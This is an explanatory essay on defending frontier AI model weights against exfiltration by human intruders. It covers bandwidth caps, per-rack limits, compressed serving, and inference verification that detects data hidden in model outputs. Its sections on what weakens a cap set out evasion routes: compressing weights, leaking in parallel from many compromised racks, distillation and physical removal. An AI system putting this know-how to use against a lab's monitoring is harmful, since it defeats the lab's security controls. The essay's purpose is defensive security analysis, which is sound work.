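In May 2025 Anthropic reported using "preliminary" controls on outgoing bandwidth, which can block suspicious traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. It hoped eventually to set limits so low that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". To do this work, Anthropic also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, much as a contractor has to trace its CUI before drawing a boundary.

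The February 2026 risk report lists these controls first of ten, but Anthropic claims only that they make large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable", which is weaker than the SL5 draft's aim of making theft infeasible. Neither the announcement nor the list gives the rate at which data can leave, the most important detail of a cap. According to rud.is, the August report still lists the controls, though they may be among the six whose caveats Anthropic redacted.

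Since April, Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, as it reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This controls where data can go but not how much. Contractors already have to meet a similar requirement, one of 110, to deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception. A lab needs both measures, because an approved route with no cap can carry the whole model, and if other routes aren't blocked by default, the model might leave by one that nobody thought to cap.

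NIST's draft on AI data centres mentions the idea in one sentence. Guo and Tomlinson write that at some high-security sites the gateways for incoming and outgoing data "can be rate-limited". They don't suggest a rate. The AI gateway in their design also has a rate limit, but such limits normally control how many requests a customer can send and would not stop an intruder who already controls the servers behind the gateway.

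### How long 2 TB takes

The time a theft takes is the size of the model divided by the rate at which data can leave.

| Outbound rate | What might need that rate | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | A fast data-centre link with no cap | 160 seconds |
| 3.2 Gbit/s | 1,000 racks serving the public | 83 minutes |
| 3.2 Mbit/s | One rack serving the public | 58 days |
| 0.5 Mbit/s | An internal research service | About a year |

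The two rows for public serving assume that a rack produces 100,000 tokens a second and that each token takes 4 bytes as plain text. The rate is a round number, not a measurement, and real rates vary widely with the model and hardware.

A cap of 0.5 Mbit/s is about the speed of an early home broadband line, but it allows about 16,000 output tokens a second. Shared among 500 researchers, that is 32 tokens a second each, several times faster than people read. A year is also a reasonable target for how long copying out the weights should take, because they lose their commercial value quickly.

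AI agents use up the allowance much faster than people do. If each agent writes 100 tokens a second continuously, 160 agents fill the connection. The SL5 draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its research, which might run 10,000 agents. If all their output crossed the boundary, the connection would have to be fast enough to carry out the model in about six days. For that to take a year again, the lab would have to keep more than 98% of the agents' output inside the enclave.

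That may be possible if most of the output is reasoning and discarded attempts. But the draft also places AI-run experiments outside the Weight Enclaves, so the code for them has to cross the boundary unless a weaker model writes it. A heavily automated lab therefore probably needs to follow the suggestion about high-level plans and accept the weaker model's mistakes.

### Serving the public

Eighty-three minutes, the time for 1,000 racks, would barely give a security team time to react. Public estimates of total traffic give longer times. A post about the compression paper, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimates that OpenAI outputs roughly 1 TB of text a day, based on scaled-up figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and 2 bytes per token. A 2 TB model could then leave in two days, or in one day at 4 bytes per token, because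 the same output would need twice the bandwidth.

A commenter on the post estimates that a large company's data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB a day. At that rate, the theft would take between five hours and two days. These estimates are guesses from outside the companies, and traffic has probably grown since. Under any of them, a single cap on all data leaving a large public service would delay a theft by hours or days.

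Greenblatt had expected a lower ratio of output to size for a lab's best model, because if running a model for customers took far more compute than training it, the lab would do better to spend more on training. On that reasoning, a model's lifetime output should be at most a few hundred or thousand times its size. An output of 1 TB a day for a year is within that range, but a cap that has to hold for the whole year would need to be hundreds of times lower.

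The delay is still useful because it gives the lab longer to see that something is wrong. An intruder who filled the whole connection would cut off every customer, and somebody would notice. An intruder who took 1% of the traffic from the 1,000 racks would need about six days. But the lab has to set the cap high enough for its busiest hour, and an intruder can use the spare capacity the rest of the time.

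The lab can also compress the answers. In Greenblatt's scheme, a weak model whose theft the lab could tolerate runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts each next word of the strong model's answer. The enclave sends only enough information to correct the predictions. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* reports that, in tests on real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18% of its original size, or 9% with small add-ons that specialised the weak model in particular subjects. At 9%, the 83 minutes for 1,000 racks would become about 15 hours.

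Asking the strong model to shorten its answer first brought the size down to about 3% on mathematics and coding problems. In the most extreme version, a small model attempts a problem and the strong model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the attempt, so only ten bits leave the enclave. This closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The method is too unreliable to sell, but a lab might use it for a few very capable models. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes layers in which more capable models face stricter limits, and the strongest model only answers questions from a weaker model that writes the text.

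Output other than text needs a much looser cap. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that half an hour of generated speech takes up about a thousand times as much data as ten pages of text. A lab could avoid some of this extra data by sending text out of the enclave to a separate speech system that doesn't hold the valuable weights.

For public serving, one cap per rack works much better than one cap around everything. A rack can hold a complete copy of the model, so it doesn't need to send weights to any other rack. An intruder who controls one rack and uses all of its outgoing traffic needs 58 days to get the model out, or about 21 months if the lab has compressed the text to 9% and tightened the cap to match. But the lab has to install and inspect 1,000 devices instead of one. It also has to cap or remove every other fast route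 out of the rack, including writes to storage, the management network and any link that moves partly processed conversations between racks. Some of these links make serving cheaper, so capping or removing them raises running costs.

A cap therefore suits internal research best, because the lab decides how much output crosses the boundary. It can also suit public serving if each rack has its own cap, though this defence is weaker when all the racks run the same software. Pretraining across several racks needs a cap around the whole cluster, which works well because hardly anything has to leave until the model is finished.

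### What weakens a cap

A thief could compress the 2 TB of weights before sending them. At the 4 bits per weight that RAND advises labs to assume, the theft would take three months at 0.5 Mbit/s instead of a year. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model 16-fold with little loss of quality, and a similar result on the trillion-weight model would cut the time to 23 days. They found some evidence that large models can be compressed further, but didn't test how well such models would work afterwards. A lab can respond by tightening the cap, but to make the theft take a year again after 16-fold compression, it would have to cut its allowance from 16,000 tokens a second to about 1,000, which is enough for a small research team but not for many agents.

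Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This seems right for a tenth of the weights but is a less safe assumption for nine-tenths, since a well-funded thief might repair the gaps with further training, at a much lower cost than training from scratch. A lab that discovers a leak halfway through should not assume that it has lost nothing.

An intruder can get around a cap on each exit by leaking data through many exits at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. Similarly, an intruder who controls 1,000 capped racks can again leak the weights in 83 minutes. This is a serious weakness because racks in a serving fleet usually run identical software, so a flaw that lets an intruder into one may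 let them into all. The same applies across sites. If ten Weight Enclaves hold the same model, and leaking it from one of them would take a year under its cap, an intruder in all ten needs about five weeks. A lab should therefore set its caps based on the total that can leave from all copies of the model, which is another reason to keep fewer copies.

A cap loose enough to be useful won't stop small secrets from leaving. At 0.5 Mbit/s, a 32-byte decryption key takes about half a millisecond to send out. A lab that combines a cap with confidential computing should therefore keep the encrypted weights behind the cap too, rather than in ordinary cloud storage.

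A cap also does little against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it uses roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the new model really improves. If each transcript is 10,000 tokens long, 10,000 of them take up 400 MB, one five-thousandth the size of the weights. The new model would usually be worse than the original, but a lab worried about distillation has to watch who receives the outputs.

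Finally, someone can physically carry the weights out. Greenblatt imagines a data centre with one entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch each other. The SL5 draft can't ban removal completely because it relies on couriers to move models between sites. The safety of a copy in transit then depends on keeping the key elsewhere.

Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, roughly guessed that there was about a 25% chance that upload limits could stop every theft short of a physical one at fairly low cost, and about a 60% chance that serious work on limits and compression would be a useful line of defence. These guesses still seem reasonable, since public traffic turned out to be large and compression has made real progress.

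### Counting and checking what leaves

The SL5 draft treats the cap as the backstop and adds other measures to catch a slow leak. The simplest is to compare the number of bytes that crossed the boundary with the number of tokens the lab knows its customers and researchers received. The byte count has to come from equipment that the intruder doesn't control. Greenblatt suggests splitting the signal in the fibre-optic cable and feeding it to several independent monitors, perhaps from different manufacturers, with no internet connection and a plain display for staff to read.

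Traffic analysis means looking for unusual patterns in the volume, timing or destination of data. Brown and colleagues warn that demand for AI services varies a lot, so a modest leak can look like a normal rise in use.

Neither measure catches an intruder who hides stolen data inside answers of normal length and sends them to accounts the intruder controls. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose checking whether the model really wrote the answers. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed can repeat the choice and should get the same token, except in rare cases where the hardware rounds slightly differently between runs.

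The check takes three steps:

1. The lab logs every question and answer along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate, isolated server reruns a random sample and measures how likely the model was to choose each token.
3. If the sample contains too many unlikely tokens, the security team investigates.

An intruder who wants to avoid the alarm can hide data only in the small differences that occur naturally. For an open model with about 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this leaves less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, while the check wrongly flags less than 1% of genuine output. The theft would therefore take at least 200 times as long. Even an intruder who controlled all 1,000 racks would need about 12 days instead of 83 minutes, and one who controlled a single rack would need more than 30 years instead of 58 days.

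Checking a sample is enough because a theft would take so many answers. If each answer is 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 bytes, even an intruder who replaced entire answers with stolen data would need 500 million of them to move 2 TB. A lab that checked one in a hundred would examine about 5 million of those. Checking takes less compute than generating the answers again, because the server can process a finished answer in one pass. It also catches ordinary software faults, so a lab has a commercial reason to do it.

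Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 to 30 billion weights, and frontier models are far larger. They assume that the intruder can't tamper with the log, predict the sample or take over the checking server, and that no data escapes through side channels such as message timing. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so it belongs inside the enclave and would be a CUI Asset under the CMMC categories. The cap is still necessary because the check covers only answers, and an intruder might try to send data out in some other form.

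### When one small file is the whole loss

A contractor can't copy this approach. At 0.5 Mbit/s, a 5 MB drawing would leave the manufacturer's network in 80 seconds. To make the theft take a year, the manufacturer would have to limit its connection to a little over one bit per second, which is too slow to send a supplier a drawing or answer an email. A drawing sent for legitimate work is as large as a stolen one, so the assumption in the SL5 draft doesn't hold here.

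A cap on outbound bandwidth could somewhat protect the manufacturer's file store as a whole. If the store holds 20,000 drawings, or 100 GB, stealing all of them at 10 Mbit/s would take 22 hours. None of the 110 requirements includes such a cap, and it would barely slow an intruder who wanted the drawing of one particular part.

The manufacturer has to check the content of each transfer, which is practical at twenty a day. A lab that serves the public sends out far too much text for people to read, and a reader would not recognize stolen weights hidden in it anyway. The lab has to rely on volume limits and automatic checks. It is in the manufacturer's position only when it has to protect something as small as a drawing, such as an algorithmic secret or a key.
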